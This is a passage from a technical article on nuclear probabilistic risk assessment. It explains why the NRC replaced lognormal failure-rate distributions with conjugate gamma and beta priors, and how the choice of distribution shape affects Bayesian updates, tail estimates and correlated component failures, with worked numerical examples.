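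The NRC has since replaced lognormals with gamma and beta distributions in its data on ordinary reactor components. But Vaddi and Yigitoglu pointed out in *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing* that new reactor designs lack the 60 years of operating experience behind light-water reactors, and that the NRC is adopting rules for them that depend on risk estimates. Designers of these reactors therefore have to estimate failure rates from equipment that is only roughly similar, as the Reactor Safety Study's analysts did in the 1970s.

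## Why did the NRC move to gamma and beta distributions?

Analysts preferred the lognormal for PRAs until the NRC replaced it with gamma and beta distributions in its models of operating plants. The agency explained the change in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007), which gives a gamma distribution for each failure rate and a beta distribution for each demand failure probability. NRC staff use these models day to day, for example to check a plant's risk analysis when the plant requests a license change. They sometimes have to combine the national figures with one plant's records, and with gamma and beta distributions they can do this by adding the plant's data to the distribution's parameters.

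### Updating by addition

A gamma distribution has two parameters, here called a and b. Its density at a failure rate λ is proportional to:

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

Suppose a plant then records x failures in T hours. If its equipment fails at a constant rate, the probability of that record is proportional to:

λ^x × exp(−λT)

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. The powers of λ add, and so do the terms in the exponent:

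λ^(a+x−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, so the whole update is:

gamma(a, b) with x failures in T hours becomes gamma(a + x, b + T)

Demand failure probabilities work the same way. The beta density at a probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the chance of x failures in n demands is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). Multiplying them gives:

beta(a, b) with x failures in n demands becomes beta(a + x, b + n − x)

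Statisticians call a prior conjugate when its posterior belongs to the same family, as it does in both of these cases.

The formulas also make *a* and *b* easy to interpret. A gamma prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours, and its mean is *a*/*b*. A beta prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The values of *a* and *b* don't have to be whole numbers.

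Kelly and Smith work through three updates for a plant that depends on diesel generators when it loses power from the grid:

| Quantity | Prior | Plant's record | Posterior | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failures, per year | gamma(1.58, 43.96) | 1 in 9.2 years | gamma(2.58, 53.16) | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Diesel fails to start, per demand | beta(0.957, 190) | 1 in 75 demands | beta(1.957, 264) | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |
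| Diesel fails to run, per hour | gamma(1.32, 1,137) | 0 in 146 hours | gamma(1.32, 1,283) | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

The prior for a running diesel is equivalent to 1,137 hours of data, and the plant adds 146 hours. The plant's record is therefore 11 percent of the total, so the mean moves 11 percent of the way from the prior mean toward the plant's own rate of zero. For failures to start, the plant contributes 75 of about 266 demands, so the mean moves 28 percent of the way from 0.0050 toward the plant's rate of 1 in 75.

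The parameters of a gamma distribution show how many hours of plant operation the prior data count for, which an error factor does not show directly. An analyst who doubts that national data should count as much as 1,137 hours at this plant can reduce both parameters in proportion, which keeps the mean and gives the plant's record more weight. The analyst also needs to store only two totals, failures and hours, regardless of how many years of records they cover or the order in which the records arrive.

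### What a lognormal prior requires

With a lognormal prior, the product that Bayes' theorem requires is:

(1/λ) × exp(−(ln λ − ln m)²/(2s²)) × λ^x × exp(−λT)

The exponent of the posterior density contains both the square of ln λ and λ. These terms do not combine, so the posterior is not lognormal. There is also no simple formula for the area under the curve, which the analyst needs to make the probabilities add up to one. Finding the mean or a percentile takes further integrals of the same kind.

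A computer can do this by direct integration, which evaluates the curve at many points and adds up the results, or by drawing a long series of random values whose distribution settles into the posterior. Kelly and Smith used random draws for a standby pump whose prior was a lognormal with a mean of 0.003 failures per demand and an error factor of 10. The pump had not failed in 36 demands. After 100,000 draws, the posterior mean was 0.0022, with a 90% interval from 0.00011 to 0.0079. Direct integration gave the same mean.

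By then this was routine work with free software. Kelly and Smith note that such integrals, once very hard, had become "Very easy (and cheap!)" to do. Smith and Koonce (2015), in slides for a more basic NRC course, included an online calculator that updates lognormal priors as well as conjugate ones. Convenience was a strong argument for conjugate priors in the 1970s but is a weaker one now.

Analysts still have reasons to start from a lognormal. Kelly and Smith mention that many generic databases use lognormals to represent uncertainty, and that experts often give order-of-magnitude estimates. To use a conjugate prior, an analyst would first have to replace the database's lognormal with an approximately equivalent gamma or beta.

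### Fitting a beta to failure counts

The NRC paid for research on gamma and beta distributions soon after the Reactor Safety Study. In *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data*, Shultis, Tillman and colleagues (1979) thought the study's lognormal had been adequate for sparse data but might not be once more failures were on record. They also wanted analysts to calculate a distribution's parameters from the data instead of choosing its median and width by judgment, as the study had done.

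They proposed a beta distribution for demand failure probabilities because it covers exactly the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes, some close to a lognormal and others very different. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* also uses conjugate priors, combining beta priors with counts of failed tests and gamma priors with running times, with reactor components as examples.

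Shultis and colleagues compared four ways of fitting a beta to records from many components. The simplest matches the mean and variance of the curve to those of the observed failure fractions. If the fractions have mean m and variance v, then:

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

a = m × (a + b)

For example, if diesels fail to start on 3 percent of demands on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, then a is about 2.2 and b is about 70.

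The four methods were tested on records from diesel engines at nuclear plants and on simulated failures from a known beta distribution, with samples of 5, 10, 20 and 50 components. The simple method almost always gave an answer and had the smallest errors in small samples, while the other three sometimes gave no answer or a completely unrealistic one. The simple method also gave wider, more cautious distributions, probably because it treats all the scatter in the failure fractions as real differences between components, although some of it is chance.

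The NRC took a long time to adopt the beta distribution. According to the NRC, a 1982 workshop for its risk programs still described component failures with error factors, by then rounded to 3, 10, 30 or 100. An NRC guide from 1985 recommended a log-uniform distribution for failure rates. The database behind the agency's 1990 study of five plants used lognormals with error factors of 3 or 10. More recent Idaho National Laboratory studies of reactor data consistently used beta distributions for demands and gamma distributions for rates.

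### Half a failure

The fitting methods need enough failures to show how components differ. For rare events, an analyst may know little more than a rough average. Atwood developed a prior for this case in *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (1994), written at the Idaho laboratory under a contract for the NRC.

Atwood wanted a prior that critics would find hard to attack, since people with "various agendas" are likely to challenge a risk assessment. The standard choice was the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to add as little information as possible. For a demand failure probability, it is beta(0.5, 0.5), equivalent to half a failure in one trial. Its mean is 0.5, so before seeing any data the analyst would expect safety equipment to fail half the time.

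This has a large effect when data are scarce. Atwood's example was a system that injects water into a boiling-water reactor when the water level is low. The NRC wanted to know whether the system's reliability had changed between 1987 and 1993. Atwood split its failures into six types, such as failing to start or being out of service for repair, and calculated an overall failure probability of 0.058 for the whole period. Using the Jeffreys prior separately for each year gave seven estimates, all higher than 0.058. Atwood called this "the Lake Wobegon effect," after the fictional town where every child is above average.

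Emergencies required the system only twice in 1993, and it was not out for repair either time. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance that it would be out for repair when needed that year is still 0.5/3, or 17 percent. Over all seven years, it was out for repair on one of 63 demands, and the same prior gives 2.3 percent.

Atwood's solution uses the vaguest possible prior with a mean set in advance. For failure rates, the derivation starts from √λ. The square root of a failure count varies by about the same amount whatever the true average is, so a given difference in √λ is about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale. The Jeffreys prior spreads probability evenly over √λ, which gives λ a density proportional to λ^(−1/2).

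Atwood then looked for the flattest distribution over √λ whose mean failure rate is a chosen value, λ₀. The measure of flatness was entropy, which is highest when probability is spread most evenly. Maximizing entropy with the mean fixed makes the logarithm of the density a straight-line function of λ, so the density over √λ is proportional to exp(−bλ). Converting back to λ gives:

density of λ ∝ λ^(−1/2) × exp(−bλ)

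This is a gamma distribution with a = 1/2. Its mean, a/b, must equal λ₀, so b = 1/(2λ₀). The prior has the same weight as observing half a failure in 1/(2λ₀) hours. If the analyst expects one failure in 1,000 hours, that is half a failure in 500 hours, and data from one month of continuous running (about 720 hours) would outweigh it.

Fixing the mean makes sense because the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the observed rate. With little data, it stays close to the prior mean, even if that prior mean is absurd. In the 1993 example, Atwood's prior with a mean of 2.3 percent gives a posterior mean of 2.1 percent instead of 17 percent. With these priors, the yearly estimates for the whole system were close to the overall figure, and their intervals were wider than the overall interval. The 1993 mean went from the highest of any year to one of the lowest.

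This prior is less neutral than the word "noninformative" suggests. It gives a 2.5 percent chance that the true rate is more than 1,000 times lower than the mean, but only a 0.16 percent chance that it is more than ten times higher. Setting λ₀ far too high therefore does little harm, but setting it far too low nearly rules out the true rate until failures start to accumulate. Atwood also pointed out that if λ₀ is itself estimated from data, the prior should reflect the uncertainty in that estimate, but did not address this problem.

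For demand failure probabilities, Atwood's exact prior is not a beta distribution, so the report includes a table of close beta approximations. The best-fitting beta has a = 0.4985 for a mean of 0.001 and a = 0.34 for a mean of 0.1. The approximation is good enough for practical use. With a mean of 0.1, the 95th percentile of the beta is the 95.7th percentile of the exact prior.

### Human errors and the limit of 1

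For most hardware, the beta distribution's upper limit of 1 makes no practical difference. When p is small, (1−p)^(b−1) is almost equal to exp(−bp), so the beta and gamma distributions are nearly the same. The NRC compared the two for a mean of 0.005 and a = 0.5, and both had a 95th percentile of 0.0192.

Human error probabilities are often high, and a lognormal can then put a large share of its probability above 1, the maximum for any probability. The NRC's SPAR-H method, which analysts use to estimate how often operators make mistakes, avoids this by using a beta distribution for the uncertainty.

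When an analyst knows only that the mean error probability is, for example, 0.3, Atwood's table gives a beta distribution with a = 0.36 and b = 0.84. Its curve has one peak near zero and another near 1, with about 18 percent of the distribution below 0.01 and about 6 percent between 0.9 and 1. An analyst who thinks that operators' chance of error is probably around 0.3 should use larger values of a and b with the same ratio.

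### The 2007 estimates

The NRC's 2007 estimates covered 171 combinations of component and failure type. Data for about 85 percent of them came from EPIX, a database of plants' failure reports that also holds estimates of how often plants used or tested each component. Most of the rest came from studies of the systems that shut reactors down.

The NRC based its methods on its *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003). The main method was empirical Bayes, which assumes that each plant has its own failure probability and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution across the industry. A computer calculates the probability of each plant's record for trial values of the distribution's parameters, a and b, and adjusts them until the product of these probabilities is as large as possible. The fitted distribution describes population variability,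 which here means how the failure probability varies from plant to plant. The NRC fitted gamma distributions to failures per hour in the same way.

A conjugate distribution also makes this step easier because the probability of each plant's record has an exact formula. With a lognormal, the computer would have to integrate numerically for every plant at every trial value.

The method works only if some plants have failures and others don't, or if their failure rates clearly differ. Most individual components had no failures, so the NRC pooled the records of similar components at each plant. Fits to individual components often gave no answer, or a value of *a* so low that it seemed unrealistic. Shultis and colleagues had found the same weakness in this kind of fit in 1979. However, pooling hides differences between machines at the same plant.

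Where the fit failed or gave an extreme answer, the NRC had fallback rules for setting a:

- If a came out below 0.3, the NRC raised it to 0.3 and recalculated b to keep the mean the same.
- If there were typically more than five failures but the plants showed almost no differences, the NRC treated them as identical and used the posterior from a Jeffreys prior, which makes a equal to the number of failures plus 0.5.
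- If there were too few failures for a fit, it set a to 0.5, as in Atwood's prior for failure rates. It used 0.5 for demand failure probabilities as well, where Atwood's table gives slightly lower values. The mean was (x + 0.5)/(n + 1) for demands and (x + 0.5)/T for hours.

These five estimates show each rule at work:

| Component and failure | Failures on record | Distribution | Mean | Error factor | How the NRC set a |
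|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start | 98 in 24,206 demands | beta(1.075, 236.2) | 0.0045 | 4.1 | Empirical Bayes |
| Diesel generator stops after the first hour | 50 in 59,875 hours | gamma(2.01, 2,370) | 0.00085 | 2.8 | Empirical Bayes |
| Standby fan fails to start | 33 in 25,099 demands | beta(0.3, 103.5) | 0.0029 | 18.6 | Raised to 0.3 |
| Standby fan stops after the first hour | 8 in 76,434 hours | gamma(8.5, 76,430) | 0.00011 | 1.7 | Plants treated as identical |
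| Check valve fails to open | 0 in 38,550 demands | beta(0.5, 38,550) | 0.000013 | 8.4 | Too few failures |

The distribution for a fan failing to start is the widest in the table because it describes large differences between plants. It is wider than the check valve's even though the fan has 33 recorded failures and the check valve has none. The fan's mean, 0.0029, is more than twice its overall failure fraction of 0.0013, probably because the fit gives plants with few demands more influence than simply totaling failures and demands would.

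The error factors in this table describe only the upper end of each distribution, whereas a lognormal's error factor describes both ends. For a gamma distribution with a = 0.5, the 95th percentile is 8.4 times the median, but the median is about 116 times the 5th percentile.

The NRC set its minimum of 0.3 because of this lower tail. It tabulated the percentiles of a beta distribution with a mean of 0.005 for different values of a:

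| a | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0048 | 0.0078 |
| 1 | 0.00026 | 0.0035 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.0023 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.0000005 | 0.0012 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.00003 | 0.029 |

With a = 0.1, the distribution gives a 5 percent chance that a component fails less than once in 300 trillion demands. The NRC considered the low percentiles for a = 0.2 and 0.1 unrealistic and set a minimum a of 0.3. That minimum is a judgment, but it has little effect on the upper end of the distribution, which changes by less than a factor of four over the whole table, and no effect on the mean.

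The NRC also separated a diesel's first hour of running from the hours after it. The average failure rate is 0.0029 in the first hour and 0.00085 afterward, about 3.4 times lower. This split makes the gamma update's assumption of a constant failure rate more reasonable.

The choice between a beta and a gamma also depends on how the failure is modeled. The NRC treated a pump's failure to start as a fixed chance per demand, mainly because plants had reported their data that way, and did not claim that this was the better model. It leaves out the effect of time spent idle. If a pump corrodes while it stands idle, its chance of failing to start grows with the time since its last test, and more frequent tests would make it more reliable.

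The NRC rounded its final figures to one of 12 values in each power of ten, such as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. This rounding changed a figure by at most about 15 percent, far less than the Reactor Safety Study's rounding could change one.

### The NRC's reasons

The NRC gave four reasons for using beta and gamma distributions:

| Reason | Kind | Does it favor them over the lognormal? |
|---|---|---|
| They are flexible enough to describe failure data | Statistical | No, because the NRC considers the lognormal similarly flexible |
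| They are natural choices if failures follow a constant probability or rate | Partly statistical | Only weakly |
| They cover the right range of values | Statistical | For the beta, yes; for the gamma, no |
| They are conjugate, so the equations for updating are simple | Practical | Yes |

The gamma is a "natural" choice for failure rates mostly because it keeps the algebra simple. A constant failure rate determines how many failures a single plant is likely to have in a given time, but not how the rate varies from plant to plant or how sure an analyst should be about it. A lognormal is therefore just as compatible with a constant rate as a gamma is.

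The argument about range also applies only to the beta, because the gamma and the lognormal both run from zero to infinity, which is the correct range for a failure rate.

The NRC did not claim that gamma and beta distributions fit the data better, which would have been the strongest statistical reason for the change. So few components had failed that attempts to find which type of distribution fit best were "inconclusive." Shultis and colleagues had expected that the lognormal might prove inadequate as failure data accumulated. Nearly 30 years later, with five years of industry-wide reports, the NRC still could not tell whether it was.

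The case for gamma distributions over lognormals was therefore mainly practical. Beta distributions also had a statistical advantage, but only for probabilities close to 1. The NRC began estimating the width of most distributions from differences between plants instead of setting it by judgment, which was probably the bigger statistical improvement. It could have done the same with lognormals, as Kelly and Atwood did for losses of grid power, but that would have taken more computing.

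The choice of distribution can still affect a plant's calculated risk, because the gamma and the lognormal have different tails.

### Updates through 2020

The NRC designed the 2007 estimates so that it could revise them regularly. It gave the example of comparing failures from 2003 to 2007 with the figures for 1998 to 2002, and replacing the old figures if performance had changed. A five-year period reflects current equipment better than a longer one, but it contains fewer failures, so the estimates are less steady.

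The first update extended the data period to cover 1998 to 2010, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events: 2020 Update*. That report, which Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) prepared for the NRC, is the third update and uses data through 2020.

Ma and colleagues warn analysts who use the new distributions as priors to check that they are consistent with the plant's own data, as O'Reilly's *Generic Failure Data* notes. The check is easy to forget in a conjugate update, because the formula always gives a reasonable-looking answer. Suppose a plant's diesels fail to start four times in 75 demands, or 5.3 percent of the time. With the 2007 distribution as the prior, the posterior mean is 1.6 percent, less than a third of the plant's own rate.

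But the same prior implies that only about four plants in a thousand would have four or more failures in 75 demands. A result this unlikely suggests that the plant's diesels differ from the rest of the industry's, for example because of a design fault or poor maintenance. In that case, the national figures are a poor guide to this plant, and the analyst should give them less weight or find out what is wrong with the diesels.

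## How much does the choice of shape change the computed risk?

A lognormal and a gamma distribution can have the same 95th percentile for a failure rate but give very different probabilities that the rate is ten times higher or lower than expected. The effect on a plant's calculated risk depends on how the fault tree uses the rate.

### Seven curves in 12 fault trees

In *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis* (1983), Martz, Beckman and colleagues at Los Alamos tested several shapes on 12 fault trees from a PRA of Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, a working pressurized-water reactor. The trees had between 13 and 259 basic events and covered systems such as emergency feedwater, high-pressure injection and the sprays inside the reactor building. Hardware failure rates came from a modified version of the Reactor Safety Study's data, and each input had a median and an error factor.

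The researchers compared the lognormal curve with the gamma, log-gamma, log-uniform, normal, uniform and log-Cauchy curves. (A quantity is log-Cauchy if its logarithm follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal curve but has much heavier tails.) They gave every curve the same 5th and 95th percentiles, ran 10,000 Monte Carlo draws for each tree, and compared the resulting distributions of the system's failure probability.

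The gamma, log-gamma, lognormal and log-uniform curves gave similar results, with nearly identical 5th and 95th percentiles for the system. The main exception was the lognormal's heavier upper tail, which generally gave the system a much higher 99th percentile. The normal and uniform curves gave higher failure probabilities overall, with narrower and more symmetric results. The log-Cauchy gave an extremely heavy upper tail.

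The running diesel, whose range is 0.0003 to 0.03 failures per hour, shows why. The table gives the median, mean and 99th percentile of five curves that share those two ends. The normal and uniform curves leave out negative values, as the researchers' simulations did.

| Curve | Median, per hour | Mean, per hour | 99th percentile, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0030 | 0.0080 | 0.078 |
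| Log-uniform | 0.0030 | 0.0075 | 0.037 |
| Gamma | 0.0060 | 0.0094 | 0.047 |
| Normal | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Uniform | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The means of the three skewed curves are within about 25 percent of each other, and the means of the symmetric curves are about twice as high. If any one of many different parts can disable a system, the system's failure probability is close to the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, so its central value depends mostly on the means of the inputs. The 99th percentiles differ by more than a factor of two even among the skewed curves. A log-Cauchy with the same two ends has a 99th percentile of about 330 failures per hour and an infinite mean.

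Martz and colleagues found the same dependence on means when they looked for a quick way to estimate a system's percentiles. Setting every lognormal input to its median gave a result below the system's median. To match the system's median, they typically had to set every input to its 63rd percentile, which is where the mean falls for a lognormal with an error factor of 3.

However, the test used mostly narrow ranges. In the high-pressure injection tree, 63 of the 69 inputs had an error factor of 3, and the other six had 10. When a gamma and a lognormal share both ends of a range, the gamma's median is only about 20 percent higher at an error factor of 3, but twice as high at 10. The trees therefore provide little evidence about inputs with error factors of 30 or 100.

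The simulations also removed some of the lognormal's upper tail, because the program discarded any run in which a draw gave a basic event a probability above 1. The injection tree's diesel generators had a median failure probability of 0.033 and an error factor of 10, so about one in 135 of their draws was above 1. The lognormal differs most from the other skewed curves at these high values, so the comparison probably understates the effect of its tail.

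The results also depended on which two percentiles the curves shared. For one tree, the researchers repeated the test with curves matched at the median and 95th percentile instead of the 5th and 95th. The gamma and log-gamma results changed the most, becoming more skewed and moving toward lower failure probabilities. For the diesel, the change lowers the gamma's mean from 0.0094 to 0.0075 per hour, and its 5th percentile from 0.0003 to 0.000014. Martz and colleagues concluded that no family of curves was best for every purpose, and that the choice depended on which features of the inputs the analyst held fixed and which feature of the result mattered.

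Gamma inputs were also much slower to simulate than lognormal ones in 1983. For the high-pressure injection tree, 10,000 runs took roughly 1,155 seconds of computer time with gamma inputs and 65 seconds with lognormal inputs.

### The same mean with different tails

Analysts often know the mean of a failure rate better than its 5th percentile, so a fair comparison can hold the mean fixed. The next table compares the lognormal for the running diesel with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and a shape parameter *a* of 0.5, the value in Atwood's prior for poorly known rates.

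| Failures per hour | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Median | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Mean | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 95th percentile | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 99th percentile | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The medians differ by about 20 percent and the 95th percentiles are almost equal, so the choice of curve makes little difference to an analyst who reports a median and an upper bound.

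The gamma and lognormal curves diverge quickly below the median. The gamma gives a 9 percent chance that the diesel's failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours, while the lognormal gives 0.8 percent. Above the 95th percentile, the lognormal has the heavier tail, and its 99.9th percentile is 2.6 times the gamma's.

### 1,000 hours without a failure

Suppose that the plant's diesels then run for 1,000 hours without failing. Updating both curves on this record gives:

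| Failures per hour, after the update | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00012 | 0.000002 |
| Mean | 0.00084 | 0.00047 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0023 | 0.0018 |

The two priors had the same mean, but the lognormal's posterior mean is 1.8 times as high as the gamma's.

The difference comes from the lower tails. The failure-free record rules out most high rates under either curve, so the upper tails no longer matter much. But the record can't distinguish a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours from one in a million hours, because either would probably have produced no failures. The probability at low rates therefore stays close to its prior value, which was much higher for the gamma than for the lognormal.

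The Reactor Safety Study set the low end of the diesel's range mainly by judgment, so an estimate from either curve after a failure-free record depends partly on an assumption about how reliable the best diesels are.

The choice of curve matters much less when failures have been recorded. If the diesels had failed eight times in the 1,000 hours, the posterior means would be 0.0076 for the lognormal and 0.0080 for the gamma.

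### When the data contradict the prior

Two widely used PRA programs, RISKMAN and CAFTA, can give different results for the same reason. *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares how they update a lognormal prior. RISKMAN divides the lognormal into bins and updates the probability of each bin. CAFTA replaces the lognormal with a gamma or beta that has the same mean and variance, then updates that distribution by addition.

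In one case, the prior for a gas turbine had a mean of 0.0085 failures per hour and an error factor of 11, and the turbine had run for 493 hours without failing. The binned method gave a posterior mean of 0.00125 per hour and the converted gamma gave 0.00026, a difference of a factor of 4.7. For a standby pump with one failure in 3,451 starts, the binned result was 47 percent higher than the gamma result.

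Lin and Johnson then tested a prior with a mean of 10 failures per million hours and an error factor of 10. Its ninety-percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 38 failures per million hours. These are some of the posterior means:

| Record | Binned lognormal, failures per million hours | Converted gamma, failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 0 failures in 100,000 hours | 3.4 | 1.4 |
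| 0 failures in 10 million hours | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 8.0 | 10 |
| 2 failures in 1 million hours | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 failures in 10 hours | 226 | 132 |
| 2 failures in 1 billion hours | 0.035 | 0.0022 |

The methods agree when the record is too short to matter or when the observed rate is near the middle of the prior, but disagree when the record points to a rate in one of the prior's tails. Lin and Johnson attribute the disagreement to small errors in the tails, which have a large effect because the prior probabilities there are so low.

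For failure-free records of up to 10 million hours, most of the disagreement between the gamma and the lognormal comes from their different shapes. A gamma with the same mean and variance as a lognormal with an error factor of 10 has a shape parameter *a* of 0.16, about half the minimum of 0.3 that the NRC allowed in its 2007 estimates. Its 5th percentile is about 800,000 times lower than the lognormal's. Matching the mean and variance does not preserve the lower tail, and the posterior after a failure-free record depends on that tail.

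In the most extreme cases, the binned method is wrong too. At a billion hours, it gives about 0.035 whether the record has zero, one or two failures, because the result cannot go below the lowest bin. For two failures, an exact lognormal update gives about 0.005, which lies between the two programs' answers. For two failures in 10 hours, the exact result is about 490 failures per million hours, more than twice what either program gives, so both programs are wrong by more than they differ from each other.

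Lin and Johnson recommend that programs warn the user when the data don't fit the prior. CAFTA's screen for this calculation showed only numbers. RISKMAN plotted the prior and posterior, but a user might not see from the plot that the data lay beyond the last bin.

### Two components that share one rate

Shape also matters when one uncertain rate appears more than once in a fault tree. Suppose two identical pumps have the same failure probability, which an analyst thinks is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The chance that both pumps fail is 0.01 percent in the first case and 0.25 percent in the second, for an average of 0.13 percent. That is 44 percent higher than the 0.09 percent the analyst would get by squaring the average failure probability of 3 percent.

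Analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, cite a 1981 article by Apostolakis and Kaplan, *Pitfalls in risk calculations*, as its source. The pumps can fail independently at their true rate, but the analyst does not know that rate, so any error in the estimate applies to both pumps. Unlike a common-mode failure, this effect does not require a shared physical cause.

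A Monte Carlo program includes the correlation if it draws one rate in each run and uses it for every component in the group. If it draws a separate rate for each component, a high draw for one pump often coincides with a low draw for the other, and the estimated mean is too low.

Song and Kim give formulas for how much the correlation multiplies the mean probability that *n* identical components all fail. Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and *a* is the gamma's shape parameter:

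lognormal: exp(n(n − 1)s²/2)

gamma: (1 + 1/a) × (1 + 2/a) × … × (1 + (n − 1)/a)

These formulas assume that the failure probabilities are small. They give the following multipliers:

| Curve | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Lognormal, error factor 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| Gamma with the same mean and variance | 2.6 | 11 |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 7.1 | 360 |
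| Gamma with the same mean and variance | 7.1 | 94 |
| Gamma with a = 0.5 | 3 | 15 |

For two components, the multiplier depends only on the mean and variance, so distributions that share both give the same multiplier. Song and Kim prove that for three or more components, the lognormal always gives a larger multiplier than the gamma with the same mean and variance.

For the running diesel, the mean failure rate is 0.008 per hour. If two diesels had independent rates, the mean chance that both fail in a given hour would be 0.000064. If they share a rate, it is 0.00045 for the lognormal and 0.00019 for the gamma with *a* = 0.5. The two distributions have the same mean and almost the same 95th percentile, but the results differ by a factor of 2.4.

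Most of that difference comes from rates that the analyst considers very unlikely. Half of the lognormal's joint failure probability comes from rates above 0.15 per hour, which is five times the top of the study's range and has about a 1 in 400 chance of being exceeded. For three components with an error factor of 10, half of the joint failure probability comes from rates more than 357 times the median, and the chance of drawing one is about 1 in 75,000. A simulation with 10,000 draws would probably include no such rate, so its estimate of the mean joint failure probability would usually be far too low. The analyst would have no sign of this, because the estimated error is calculated from the same draws and would also be too low.

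Data can reduce the multiplier, but how much depends on the curve. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the lognormal's multiplier for two diesels falls from 7.1 to about 1.8, because the record rules out the high rates that accounted for most of the multiplier. The gamma's multiplier stays at 3, because a failure-free record changes *b* but not *a*. After eight failures in 1,000 hours, both multipliers are about 1.1.

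### Coupled rates in the Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study had already tried sharing failure rates between components, a method termed failure rate coupling in Appendix IV. Its example is a system that is disabled only if two relays both fail. Each relay normally fails once in 1,000 demands, so the chance that both fail is one in a million. If a manufacturing defect raises both rates to one in 100, that chance rises 100-fold, to one in 10,000.

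The analysts ran their Monte Carlo program twice to estimate the effect on whole systems. The first run drew a separate rate for every component. The second used one rate for all relays in a system, another for all pumps, and so on. They did not apply this coupling to human errors or to the time that equipment was out for testing and maintenance.

The study's table of results covers ten systems at two reactors. Coupling roughly doubled the upper end of the 90 percent range in eight of them and raised it about fourfold in the other two. The NRC reported that the medians changed only slightly and that the effect was smaller than an order of magnitude. For one reactor's high-pressure recirculation system, the median did not change, but the range's error factor rose from about 2.3 to 4.4.

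These results are much smaller than the sevenfold increase for two components that share a failure rate with an error factor of 10. The NRC explained that single failures, human errors and maintenance dominated the systems in the study. A single failure involves only one component, so no other component shares its rate. Most of the study's hardware also had an error factor of 3, which gives a multiplier of only 1.6 for a pair.

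The table also omits means, which coupling changes most, and lists only medians and ranges. If two components with lognormal failure rates must both fail, the median of the joint probability is the same whether or not they share a rate. But when each rate has an error factor of 10, sharing a rate raises the error factor of the joint probability from 26 to 100 and increases its mean sevenfold. For the high-pressure recirculation system, fitting lognormals to the two ranges suggests that coupling raised the mean by about a third.

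The analysts used the coupled results for the systems where the effect was larger. They noted that this also partly protected against errors from estimating the component data together.

### Core damage frequency

The correlation usually has little effect on a plant's total core damage frequency. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, describes comparisons by EPRI between totals from simulations that included the correlation and totals from simply putting the mean of every input into the model. The differences were very small. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

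Choi gives two reasons. Many different accidents contribute to the total, and only some require two components of the same type to fail. Plants also use more of their own records now, so fewer components share one generic distribution.

Some individual accidents are exceptions. Song and Kim's example is a leak of reactor coolant out of the containment building through a low-pressure system connected to the reactor. Several valves normally separate the two, and analysts usually use one failure-rate distribution for all valves of the same type. If three such valves have to fail and their shared rate has an error factor of 5, the correlation raises the mean frequency of the leak about 18-fold with a lognormal and 11-fold with a gamma of the same mean and variance. Because this leak bypasses containment, it can matter for public health even if it adds little to the core damage frequency.

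A PRA program can also drop such an accident before the simulation starts. To save time, these programs discard combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cutoff, and they calculate that probability without the correlation. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and two valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0009. The program multiplies the two means, gets 0.8 in a million, and drops the pair. If both valves share a lognormal with an error factor of 10, the mean joint probability is 5.7 in a million, which is above the cutoff.

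According to Choi, the American industry standard for PRA requires analysts to include the correlation in the mean core damage frequency when it is significant, and its most demanding category requires a full simulation. Under the NRC's guidance, analysts in any category should check whether the correlation matters in the significant accidents. Under EPRI's guidance, they may use the simpler calculation with mean inputs if no failure combination that dominates the result contains components with a shared failure rate.

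When no inputs share a rate, the simpler calculation is almost exact, as Deng (2018) noted in slides for a risk assessment conference. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The shape of each input's curve therefore has no effect on the mean result once the analyst has fixed the input's mean. But many analysts start from a range, and the mean then depends on which curve they fit to it. For the diesel's range, the three skewed curves gave means between 0.0075 and 0.0094 per hour. The differences are larger for wider ranges.

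An analyst can use any of the common skewed curves to compute the median or 95th percentile for a system with many contributors, most with error factors near 3. The same is true for a component with several recorded failures at a rate that was plausible under the prior. A sensible analyst would repeat the calculation with a second curve for a 99th percentile, for backups that share an uncertain rate, or for a component that has never failed. If the two answers differ by a factor of five, the data are not enough to determine the risk, and reporting only one answer would hide that.

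## What did the EPA and the NRC advise on choosing Monte Carlo inputs?

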